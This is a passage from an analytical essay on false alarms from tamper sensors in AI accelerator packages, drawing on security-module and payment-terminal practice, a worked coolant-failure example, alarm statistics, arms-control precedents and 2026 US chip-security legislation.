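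The argument for reversible steps is that a sensor reading seldom proves an intrusion and a quick response doesn't have to be permanent. Intel's FPGA gives the customer's logic about 5 milliseconds to clean up, then carries out the response even if the logic hasn't signaled back. Infineon's *PSOC Edge MCU* (2025) reports about 25 milliseconds for a microcontroller to wake from a low-power mode and start its response. An accelerator could stop computing and erase its working keys in a similar time and still be repairable.

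A response also has to survive a power cut. PolarFire sets a flag when an erasure begins and, if the erasure is interrupted, resumes it at the next start. This doesn't stop an attacker who never restarts the chip and examines its memory with laboratory equipment, so a system that protects secrets needs a battery or stored charge to complete the erasure.

The response needed depends on what the sensor is for. If it protects secrets, the package should erase them at once, and a false alarm does little harm if the owner has copies elsewhere. If it helps prove past use, logging the alarm and withdrawing attestation are usually enough, provided the package also erases its signing key so that an intruder can't forge claims.

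Preventing future misuse is harder, because erasing keys helps only if the accelerator can't run without them. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting something essential, such as the firmware or tuned operating coefficients. They doubt this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who could unlock every device after obtaining the firmware once, perhaps from a rogue employee at the manufacturer. Coefficients measured separately for each chip would be harder to share, though an attacker might be able to measure them again.

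This is the strongest reason to disable the chip permanently, and Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do it. Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage into the chip, which would suit existing designs because the main die needs no changes. Thousands or millions of antifuses, which become permanent connections under high voltage, could also make the chip inoperable, but the designer would have to build them in. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn critical parts of the chip. Each of these could destroy a good accelerator by accident, and a manufacturer can't test the complete response on a part it intends to sell.

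A reasonable compromise is to lock the accelerator immediately but recoverably after every alarm, and to destroy it only on evidence that heat and ordinary wear are very unlikely to produce, such as an opened enclosure together with several cut wires. Attackers who know this rule will try to avoid triggering destruction, so the lockout still has to be hard to undo. A timer that destroys any package not restored within, say, 90 days would be dangerous after a mass lockout, because it could destroy good hardware still waiting for inspection.

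### What security modules and payment terminals do

Hardware security modules (HSMs) show how such rules work in practice, although they are smaller and cooler than accelerators and usually protect their owners. Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* separates "soft" from "hard" tampering. Outside −2 to 80 °C, the module stays in reset until the temperature returns to that range. Above 88 °C or below −40 °C, it registers a hard tamper. The eight degrees between the upper limits may be enough for an HSM, but an accelerator that lost its coolant could cross them in less than two seconds. Both levels also have a code for an indeterminate cause, so Thales evidently expects some events whose cause the module can't identify.

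On the Luna network modules described in Thales' *Tamper Events*, mild temperature and voltage excursions produce warnings that clear themselves. More serious ones halt the module. By default, its contents survive, and the customer's security officer has to clear the event before the module can resume work. The customer can choose a stricter policy that deletes the module's contents, which staff then have to restore from a backup. Under either policy, the contents are also deleted if the battery is removed or depleted.

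Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a harsher rule for two of its nShield modules, which erase their unprotected secrets and enter an error state if the temperature or voltage is abnormal or a sensor fails. One of them, the Solo XC, also does this when its battery is low. Staff then examine the module and its surroundings. They may restart it if they find a harmless cause and their security policy allows it. If they can't find the cause, they have to treat the module as compromised and either destroy it or return it to Entrust for destruction.

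Backup batteries can cause false alarms. Some of Entrust's network modules keep theirs in the fan tray, and Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* warns that if the mains power is off, staff must fit a new tray within an hour to avoid a tamper event. Entrust guarantees these batteries for at least three years, which is less than the working life of many accelerators. The closest thing to a public field notice on the subject is Entrust's *nShield Security World Release Notes*, which advises customers who leave a module without power before a firmware upgrade to remove the battery so that it doesn't drain. In an accelerator fleet, batteries fitted in the same month could run low together, and nobody could replace one sealed inside an enclosure that must never be opened.

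Products also differ in whether maintenance triggers a tamper response. Replacing a fan tray or power supply doesn't trigger one in Entrust's network modules, because both parts are outside the security boundary. Opening the fan bay does trigger one in the module described in Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior*. The system using that module raises an offline alarm within 30 seconds and doesn't recover by itself. Entrust's arrangement is better for accelerators, because technicians work on cooling equipment far more often than anyone attacks it.

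Payment terminals get rougher handling than accelerators. *What Does It Mean When an EFTPOS Terminal Has “Tampered”?* (2026), from the New Zealand supplier EFTPOS Central, describes most tamper events as accidental and lists drops, pressure on the casing, extreme environments and component failure among the causes. Bank of America's *SP30 PIN Pad* (2025) adds cracked shells and removed screws. Suppliers interpret tamper messages differently. Adyen's *Tampered* tells merchants that the message means a security breach, while ROLLER (2026) tells them the terminal may be faulty or damaged.

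None of these vendors publishes how many events occur or what share are false. EFTPOS Central's "not usually" is a supplier's judgement, and a supplier that sees many broken terminals may not recognize a well-hidden attack. The manuals are useful for causes and recovery steps but give no rate to compare with 14 FIT.

### Finding the cause

Diagnosis starts with preserving the evidence. A tamper event on the Luna modules resets the hardware, and the host sees only a failed connection until a reboot. The usual command then shows only the latest event, even if there were several. Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* groups voltage faults, overheating and an opened cover in one entry, with the same log search phrases for all three. An accelerator should save its sensor readings, temperatures, supply voltage and workload from before the alarm in protected memory, and keep recording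 afterwards, because a harmless first alarm could otherwise hide an intrusion a few minutes later.

The investigator next compares the package with neighbouring ones. *Tamper detection system* (Wade and Hafemann, 2018), a patent now held by Square, describes a card reader that uses measurements from similar devices nearby to judge whether temperature, humidity or pressure caused a change in its own measurements. For accelerators, the investigator would also check coolant flow, power events, recent maintenance and software updates. Even if a shared cause explains why readings shifted across many packages, it doesn't clear every package, because an owner could disturb the cooling on purpose to hide one break-in among many false alarms.

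The investigator then checks the measuring circuit against a component of known value and repeats the reading at the enrollment temperature with the cooler still in place. Removing the cooler first could change the reading and invalidate the comparison. A technician should take the package out for inspection only after these checks. X-rays can reveal drilled copper and added wires, and ultrasound can reveal separated layers. The table shows what usually distinguishes the causes.

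| Evidence | Heat or moisture | Wear | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Follows temperature or humidity | Grows over months, or comes and goes at cold starts | Often starts within seconds |
| Back at enrollment conditions | Shift disappears | Shift usually remains | Shift remains |
| Nearby packages | Often shift too | Shift at different times | Usually unaffected |
| Location | Much of the sensor | Corners, die edges and joints | Along a route to a useful circuit |
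| Inspection | No damage | Cracks or separated layers | Holes, tool marks or added wires |

An investigation may not be able to determine whether tampering caused the alarm. A wire may snap cleanly with no earlier faults, the sensor may fail and lose its history, or the log may have a gap from a week without power. A skilled attacker can also repair a hole well enough to fool an inspector.

The chance that a package has been breached despite a clean inspection depends on how common tampering is. Suppose inspectors miss 10% of real intrusions. With 12 false alarms a year and one real intrusion every five years, false alarms outnumber real ones by 60 to 1, and about one in 600 packages restored after a clean inspection has been breached. If real and false alarms are equally common, the figure is one in 11. Entrust's rule of destroying any module with an unexplained alarm would be affordable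 for isolated accelerator alarms, since the fleet would lose three packages a year if a quarter of the 12 false alarms stayed unexplained.

### Who can authorize restoration

The customer usually decides whether to restore an HSM after a tamper alarm. Restoring the keys on Entrust's network modules takes a quorum of administrator cards, which guards against one dishonest employee but not against the customer as a whole. An accelerator under a governance scheme, however, enforces rules on its own owner. If the owner alone could clear an alarm, an owner who had bypassed the guarantee processor could clear the resulting alarm.

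Some payment terminals stay locked after a tamper alarm until the manufacturer approves their reactivation. Under the procedure in WizarPOS's *Learning Tampered Events*, the terminal deletes its payment keys, locks itself and writes a "token file". The owner submits this file with an account of the incident, and if WizarPOS approves, it sends back a reactivation file that works once. The procedure doesn't mention a physical inspection. Relying on the owner's account may be acceptable when a shop has dropped its terminal, but an accelerator owner with a reason to cheat would write a plausible one.

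Letting a single outside party control restoration also creates risks. A manufacturer might restore accelerators too readily to keep its customers happy, and a regulator could delay restoration to put pressure on an operator. A thief who stole the only signing key could unlock the whole fleet. Petrie and Aarne want updates to the guarantees to require approval from enough stakeholders named in advance, with different groups for different kinds of update. Restoration could require similar approval.

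Restoring a locked accelerator could require approval from any two of the manufacturer, the regulator and an independent inspection body. If each answers within a day 95% of the time, independently, two approvals arrive within a day in 99.3% of cases. Requiring all three would reduce that to 86%. However, the two-party rule lets two dishonest or compromised parties restore a breached package.

Each approval should name one package and one alarm, and expire soon, so nobody can reuse it after a later intrusion. The restored package also needs new keys, because an intruder may have copied the old ones before the erasure. The old keys should be revoked, which is the term Entrust's *Security Incident and Response* uses for making sure nobody trusts a compromised key again.

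### Re-enrollment after an alarm

If the reading returns to its old reference, the authority can restore the package without changing the sensor. The sensor needs re-enrollment only if the reading has changed lastingly. *FORTRESS* (Garb, Obermaier and colleagues, 2021) includes re-enrollment in the key-generation scheme of a battery-free hardware security module with a capacitive envelope, as part of a secure life cycle that also covers shipment.

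An enclosure that generates its key from its own capacitances is much safer to re-enroll before an alarm than after one. While the enclosure can still reproduce its old key, doing so shows that it has changed only a little, and the module can then adopt a new reference. Once the enclosure has drifted too far to reproduce the key, an inspector has to establish that the module is intact, and any secrets encrypted with the old key have to be restored from a backup. Operators should therefore schedule re-enrollment as maintenance while the readings are still within limits.

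An owner who has drilled into a package could blame the alarm on cracked underfill and ask for a new reference that includes the hole. To prevent this, the authority should keep the original enrollment data and approve a new reference only if the inspection explains the whole difference from the original, in size and location. A package that needs re-enrollment again a few months later should probably be retired.

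The sensor must also still be able to detect an attack with the new reference. In one version of Wade and Hafemann's card reader, software sets a new threshold after an environmental change and can disable a conductor that is prone to false alarms. Disabling a wire in an accelerator's mesh would stop its false alarms but leave a strip unguarded. If a wire is permanently broken, the manufacturer must either show that the neighbouring wires still cover the gap or retire the package.

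### Forty alarms in one row

In this example, which uses invented figures, a row of eight racks with 72 packages each shares one coolant loop. A pump slows down, which is an ordinary fault, and packages in the two racks farthest from it warm from 53 °C to around 80 °C within a minute. The manufacturer had tested the sensor's temperature correction only up to 70 °C. Forty packages raise an alarm, stop computing and erase their working keys, and the training job halts.

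At 14 FIT, the chance of an isolated false alarm among the row's 576 packages in any given hour is about 1 in 120,000. Forty alarms in a minute must have a shared cause, and the coolant log shows one. The operator saves the sensor records from the whole row and keeps the 40 packages locked while repairing the pump, because the heat would set off the alarms again if they were restored earlier.

According to the records, the other 104 packages in the two racks shifted in the same way but stayed just inside their thresholds. When returned to the enrollment temperature, 37 of the 40 match their old references. Their shifts had followed the temperature throughout, their measuring circuits pass the check and their seals are intact. If one of the 37 had been breached, an inspector who scanned ten of them at random would have a 73% chance of missing it. The approving parties therefore rely on the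 complete sensor record of each package, with the scans as an extra check. They sign an approval for each of the 37, which keep their old references and receive new keys.

The remaining three accelerators need individual decisions. The first has a small shift across most of its capacitive sensor. Ultrasound shows that the film has lifted slightly along one edge but has no hole. The lifting explains the size and position of the shift. The authority approves re-enrollment after the manufacturer confirms that the sensor still responds normally.

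The second has a broken mesh wire. Its log lists brief open circuits at nine cold starts over the previous three months, and an X-ray shows a crack at a corner of the die. Fatigue almost certainly caused the break, but the neighbouring wires don't cover the gap it left, so the operator retires the package.

The third package's values shifted with the others', but 12 neighbouring values moved again four minutes later, while the package was cooling. No other package did the same, and neither X-rays nor ultrasound show any damage. The cause may be a crack too fine to see or a careful repair. The authority refuses to restore the accelerator and revokes its keys.

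The operator loses two of the 40 packages. If the first response had been permanent, the operator would have lost all 40, worth about $2.8 million. Before the next pump failure, the manufacturer has to extend the temperature correction beyond 80 °C or make the packages cut their power sooner. Raising the threshold would also prevent the alarms, but the manufacturer would have to repeat the drilling trials on hot packages to find out which attacks the sensor now misses.

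## What false alarms do to the credibility of chip governance

In the coolant example, the authority refuses to restore an accelerator that may only have a crack too fine to see. If a crack did cause the alarm, an honest owner has lost the package and now has a record of suspected tampering. An alarm from an ordinary security module suggests that someone has attacked the owner, but under a governance scheme the owner is the main suspect.

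An alarm could also have legal consequences. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a proposed addition to the annual US defense bill, would allow the Commerce Department to require companies to report evidence of tampering with exported AI chips. Breaking these rules would violate export-control law, which carries civil and criminal penalties. The amendment doesn't call for tamper sensors, but if exported chips had them, a false alarm caused by a slow coolant pump could lead a company to name an innocent operator in a report to the government.

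### How many alarms are real

Suppose someone opens one package a year in the example fleet of 100,000, and the sensors detect 95% of intrusions. The fleet then averages 0.95 real alarms a year. At 100 FIT it also has about 88 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 87.6) ≈ 1%.

At 1 FIT, the fleet has about 0.9 false alarms a year, and the chance that an alarm means an intrusion rises to 52%. The sensor detects 95% of intrusions at both false-alarm rates, but people easily mistake that figure for the chance that an alarm is real.

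Inspection changes these odds. The table uses guesses that inspectors miss 10% of breaches, as assumed earlier, and wrongly see signs of tampering in 2% of intact packages, for instance by mistaking a crack for a tool mark.

| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real | If inspectors find signs of tampering | If they find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 FIT | 1% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 14 FIT | 7% | 78% | 0.8% |
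| 1 FIT | 52% | 98% | 10% |

At a false-alarm rate of 100 FIT, two-thirds of the owners whose packages fail inspection are innocent, so an alarm and a suspicious mark are not enough to justify a penalty. At 1 FIT they are nearly enough, but a clean inspection is also less reassuring.

A second, independent piece of evidence can make tampering much easier to distinguish from a false alarm. Suppose the building's access records show an unexplained visit in half of real intrusions and 5% of false alarms. Such a visit multiplies the odds of an intrusion by ten, which at 100 FIT raises the chance of tampering after a failed inspection from 33% to 83%. This works only if the same harmless cause doesn't produce both the failed inspection and the unexplained visit. A technician who refits a cold plate without logging the job leaves an unexplained visit and may also shift the sensor reading.

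One intrusion a year is also a guess, and existing chips offer no way to check it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips into China. But smugglers have little reason to open a package with no enforcement circuit inside. If the example fleet had one intrusion every five years, only about one alarm in 460 would be real at 100 FIT.

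An owner might also follow the rules for years and then open thousands of packages. The total number of alarms would then be evidence of tampering, even if no single alarm proved it. If 88 false alarms are expected in a year, 110 or more would occur by chance in only about 1% of years. The owner could therefore hide about 20 openings in a normal year. Twenty accelerators add very little computing power, but opening them might be enough to learn how to defeat the sensor on all the others.

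### What repeated false alarms change

The first harm is that inspectors stop taking alarms seriously. At 100 FIT, they investigate about 93 alarms for each real one. If four inspectors share the cases, each sees a real intrusion about once in four years and will be tempted to read the log and skip the X-ray. If this shorter inspection catches 50% of breaches instead of 90%, the authority clears a breached package about once every two years instead of once every ten.

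US police departments have found that well over 90% of burglar alarm calls are false, and in 2000 Salt Lake City's police stopped responding to most burglar alarms until someone at the scene had confirmed a reason to come. This policy is a sensible way to use limited staff, but a chip authority that adopted it for tamper sensors would need someone it trusted inside the owner's building to confirm its alarms.

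Staffing could be a problem for chips too. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that a bill to track exported AI chips would add work for ten full-time employees, who would write rules, process licenses and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't include tamper alarms, since the bill doesn't require sensors. If a million exported packages had sensors with a false-alarm rate of 100 FIT, the ten employees would get 876 false alarms a year, or about one per employee every three working days, on top of their other duties.

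False alarms also give violators an excuse. At 100 FIT, harmless causes explain about 99% of alarms, so an authority that rejected every claim of cracked underfill would punish mostly innocent owners. A violator can make the excuse more believable by running the fleet hot, restarting it often from cold or neglecting the coolant, all of which cause extra false alarms and look like poor maintenance.

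The third harm is to owners' trust. In the flexHEG design, nobody can trigger the detection system remotely, but an owner whose accelerators have stopped has no easy way to confirm this. Chips can arouse suspicion even without tamper sensors. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chips after US lawmakers called for location tracking, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. If a heat wave locked thousands of accelerators during a trade dispute, many owners would probably assume that a foreign government had shut them down.

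They would be partly right, because an authority that controls restoration can keep an accelerator off after an alarm. It can't choose when the alarm happens, but 88 false alarms a year would give it plenty of opportunities.

### Experience from arms control

Governments have argued over ambiguous alarms before. On 22 September 1979, a US Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light typical of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. The satellite was ten years old, and its two light sensors gave readings that didn't quite agree, which left room for a harmless explanation. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion and suggested that sunlight had reflected off debris from a small meteoroid impact. Other government analysts thought it was a bomb test, and the dispute was never settled.

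In August 1997, seismic stations detected a small tremor near Russia's nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya. US officials suspected a secret test and asked Russia to explain. Seismologists then located the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the site, and by November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear test. The suspicion lasted more than two months, even though several stations had recorded the event and outside scientists could check the data. A false tamper alarm may be harder to disprove, because usually the only record of the event comes from the sensor in the package.

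The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with false alarms more routinely. When its statisticians check whether nuclear material is missing from a facility, they usually set the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies inspectors have to investigate. The agency also distinguishes an inconsistency in the records, which often has an innocent explanation, from a sign of possible diversion. A chip authority could similarly classify a sensor reading as unexplained without accusing anyone of tampering.

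The IAEA's 5% false-alarm probability would be far too high for accelerators. If each of the 100,000 packages had a 5% chance of a false alarm every year, or about 5,700 FIT, the fleet would have about 5,000 false alarms a year.

The comparison with IAEA seals also fails in other ways. A seal usually sits on a container or cabinet, away from anything like the heat and load swings of an accelerator. If it breaks, inspectors can measure the nuclear material behind it again, but a breached accelerator may contain the same silicon as before, with one wire rerouted. A broken seal also doesn't shut down a reactor, so the operator loses little while inspectors investigate. These cases show how people respond to ambiguous signals, but they don't provide a false-alarm rate that a chip designer could use.

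### Disable the chip or send an inspector

Supporters of automatic disablement worry most about owners who won't let inspectors in. One proposal described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would put thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each controlling an essential piece of logic. The blocks need a signed license at regular intervals, and the chip stops working if the license expires. In a milder version, the chip drops to 1% of its performance. Another proposal is region locking, which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location.

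These mechanisms don't need a tamper sensor to stop a chip, but they can also lock out honest owners. A broken license server or a long network outage would stop those owners' chips, possibly all at once. A grace period would prevent most of these lockouts but would also give a violator more time.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, supports both inspection and disablement. It recommends making chips tamper-evident as a promising and relatively feasible next step, which could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Later generations would move toward full tamper-proofing, so that inspections matter less. The report also proposes a security module that blocks any chip without valid firmware and, where required, an up-to-date operating license.

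*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues more directly for tamper evidence and takes the IAEA as its model. The IAEA combines accounting for nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, so its conclusions don't depend on any single seal. The paper rates on-site inspection as deployable now and hardware off-switches as still needing research. But inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

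The choice depends mainly on whether inspectors can get in before a violation does much harm. Opening accelerators is slow. An owner with ten workbenches running day and night would need nearly 14 months to open the whole example fleet if each package took an hour. Sensors that only reported tampering would reveal the effort within days, leaving inspectors time to respond. Inspection is therefore the better first response wherever the owner has agreed to it, because a false alarm then leads to a visit rather than the loss of an accelerator.

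The case for disabling chips is stronger in a country that refuses entry to inspectors, or where one stolen secret would unlock every chip at once. But a wrongful lockout is also hardest to correct in those cases. Inspectors who can't enter the country can neither confirm an intrusion nor clear an innocent owner.

### What chipmakers object to

Nvidia objects to more than the harm false alarms would do. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that GPUs should not have kill switches or backdoors, because a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared such mechanisms to the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. He distinguished kill switches and backdoors from features such as remotely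 wiping a lost phone, which the phone's owner controls.

CNAS had already answered part of this argument. It holds that on-chip governance does not need secret monitoring or insecure backdoors, because owners can prove specific claims about their computing without revealing the rest. Some commercial products already include hardware licenses, but CNAS accepts that today's versions would need hardening against attackers with physical access.

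Another reply is to divide control of the off switch, for example by requiring approval from a majority of a named group of governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. It treats the main objection to remote disablement as political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much power over their computing.

These replies address secret access and deliberate misuse better than they address accidents. Sharing control among ten governments doesn't stop a coolant failure from locking a row of accelerators, or an attacker from breaking into a data center's cooling controls and heating the packages until their sensors respond. Reber's objection therefore applies to some extent even to a chip that no outsider can switch off directly. Making the first response recoverable would limit the damage, and keeping the cooling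 controls off outside networks would make the attack harder.

The industry has also objected to location tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Foster's account is right, it concerns software that reports a location, a much easier problem than preventing false alarms from a tamper mesh as the package heats and warps.

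### US law in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, US chip-security legislation was close to passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the vote as 42 to 0. Faisal reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, whose final text was still to come. One advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

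The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggling. Huizenga's amendment, a June version of the act written for the defense bill, lists ways to show that an exported chip is where it should be. Companies could allow periodic audits, have a trusted firm attest that it still controls the chips, or use software that exchanges signals with a server at a known location. The Commerce Department could accept other methods.

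None of the named methods needs a tamper sensor in the package. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a location check that involves physical changes to hardware, though that wording does not forbid either one. It also does not direct the department to cover chips inside the United States, so many of the largest American training clusters could remain outside the rules.

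Within two years of enactment, the department would have to assess the feasibility, reliability and cost of ways to prevent tampering, including any effect on chip performance and any new security weaknesses. It could then take up to two more years to require the methods it chose. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original 2025 bill set a one-year deadline for the assessment. The committee's March version also required a rule on reporting tampering, but Huizenga's later text makes that rule optional.

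There appears to be no federal requirement for tamper sensors on AI accelerators, and the bill texts examined here would not directly create one. Nvidia is already checking GPU locations without such sensors. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free monitoring software. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a system that covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates location from server data and communication delays.

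Location checks can also raise false alarms, but these are easier to resolve. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so an extra 10 milliseconds on a round trip makes a chip look up to 1,000 km farther away. The operator can repeat the check once the network is less busy, and the chip keeps working in the meantime. If Nvidia published how often honest customers fail the check and how it resolves those cases, designers of a tamper-alarm scheme could learn from its experience.

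### What to agree before the first alarm

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the owners, the manufacturer and the authority had agreed on the rules beforehand. Existing proposals contain parts of such an agreement. The rest of what follows is inferred from the earlier calculations.

The first step should be to publish an expected alarm rate, which Petrie and Aarne's proposal doesn't give. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published false-positive rates for detecting AI training from power use, and argues that regulators need them before relying on it. The same applies to tamper sensors. At a published rate of 14 FIT, an owner of 10,000 packages should expect about 1.2 false alarms a year. Five or more in a year would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so that many could trigger a review of both the owner and the sensor.

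The expected rate of false alarms should also depend on operating conditions. Otherwise an honest operator in a hot climate would look more suspicious than one with better cooling.

The manufacturer should share its test data, although publishing everything would help attackers. CNAS recommends having expert teams try to break the protections and offering a public prize for finding weaknesses in today's chips. The manufacturer could reasonably publish how intact sensors behave as they heat and age, since owners need this information to contest an alarm. Approved laboratories could keep maps of weak spots private until the manufacturer has fixed those spots.

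Owners also need a way to appeal. Huizenga's amendment would give companies "reasonable time" to check or repair a security mechanism before they have to report a failure. This is useful, but it is not an appeal, and other parts of the text could make appeals harder. The amendment adopts two sections of existing export-control law. One keeps much of the information companies submit confidential, and the other exempts export-control decisions from most of the procedures and court review that usually apply to federal agencies. The department could presumably still publish total alarm numbers, but an owner might struggle to find a court that would hear an appeal.

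A fair appeal would let the owner see the package's full sensor record and have an independent laboratory repeat the inspection. A panel that includes neither the manufacturer nor the owner would then decide by a fixed date. The panel should be able to rule the alarm "unexplained", which would retire the package without penalizing the owner.

None of the proposals sets out how an authority should treat a cluster of alarms. It could treat simultaneous alarms, such as those in the coolant example, as a single incident and accuse nobody until investigators have checked for shared causes. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of the locked packages, in case the owner had used the failure as cover for tampering. If ten of 1,000 locked packages had been breached, inspectors would need to check about 260 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one breached package. That is a lot of work,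 but the owner would know in advance how many packages inspectors would take and why.

The case for compensating wrongful lockouts is also an inference. Compensation for isolated alarms would be cheap. At 14 FIT and the earlier estimate of $179,000 per recoverable lockout, the example fleet would need about $2.2 million a year, or $22 per package. A mass lockout that idled the whole fleet for a week would cost more than 75 years of those payments, so it would need separate insurance or a government guarantee.

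A manufacturer that has to compensate owners for false alarms has a good reason to build sensors that raise fewer of them, but it also has a reason to loosen the thresholds until the sensors miss real attacks. An independent body should therefore approve any change to a threshold. Owners should recover slightly less than they lost, or an operator with idle accelerators could profit by letting them overheat.
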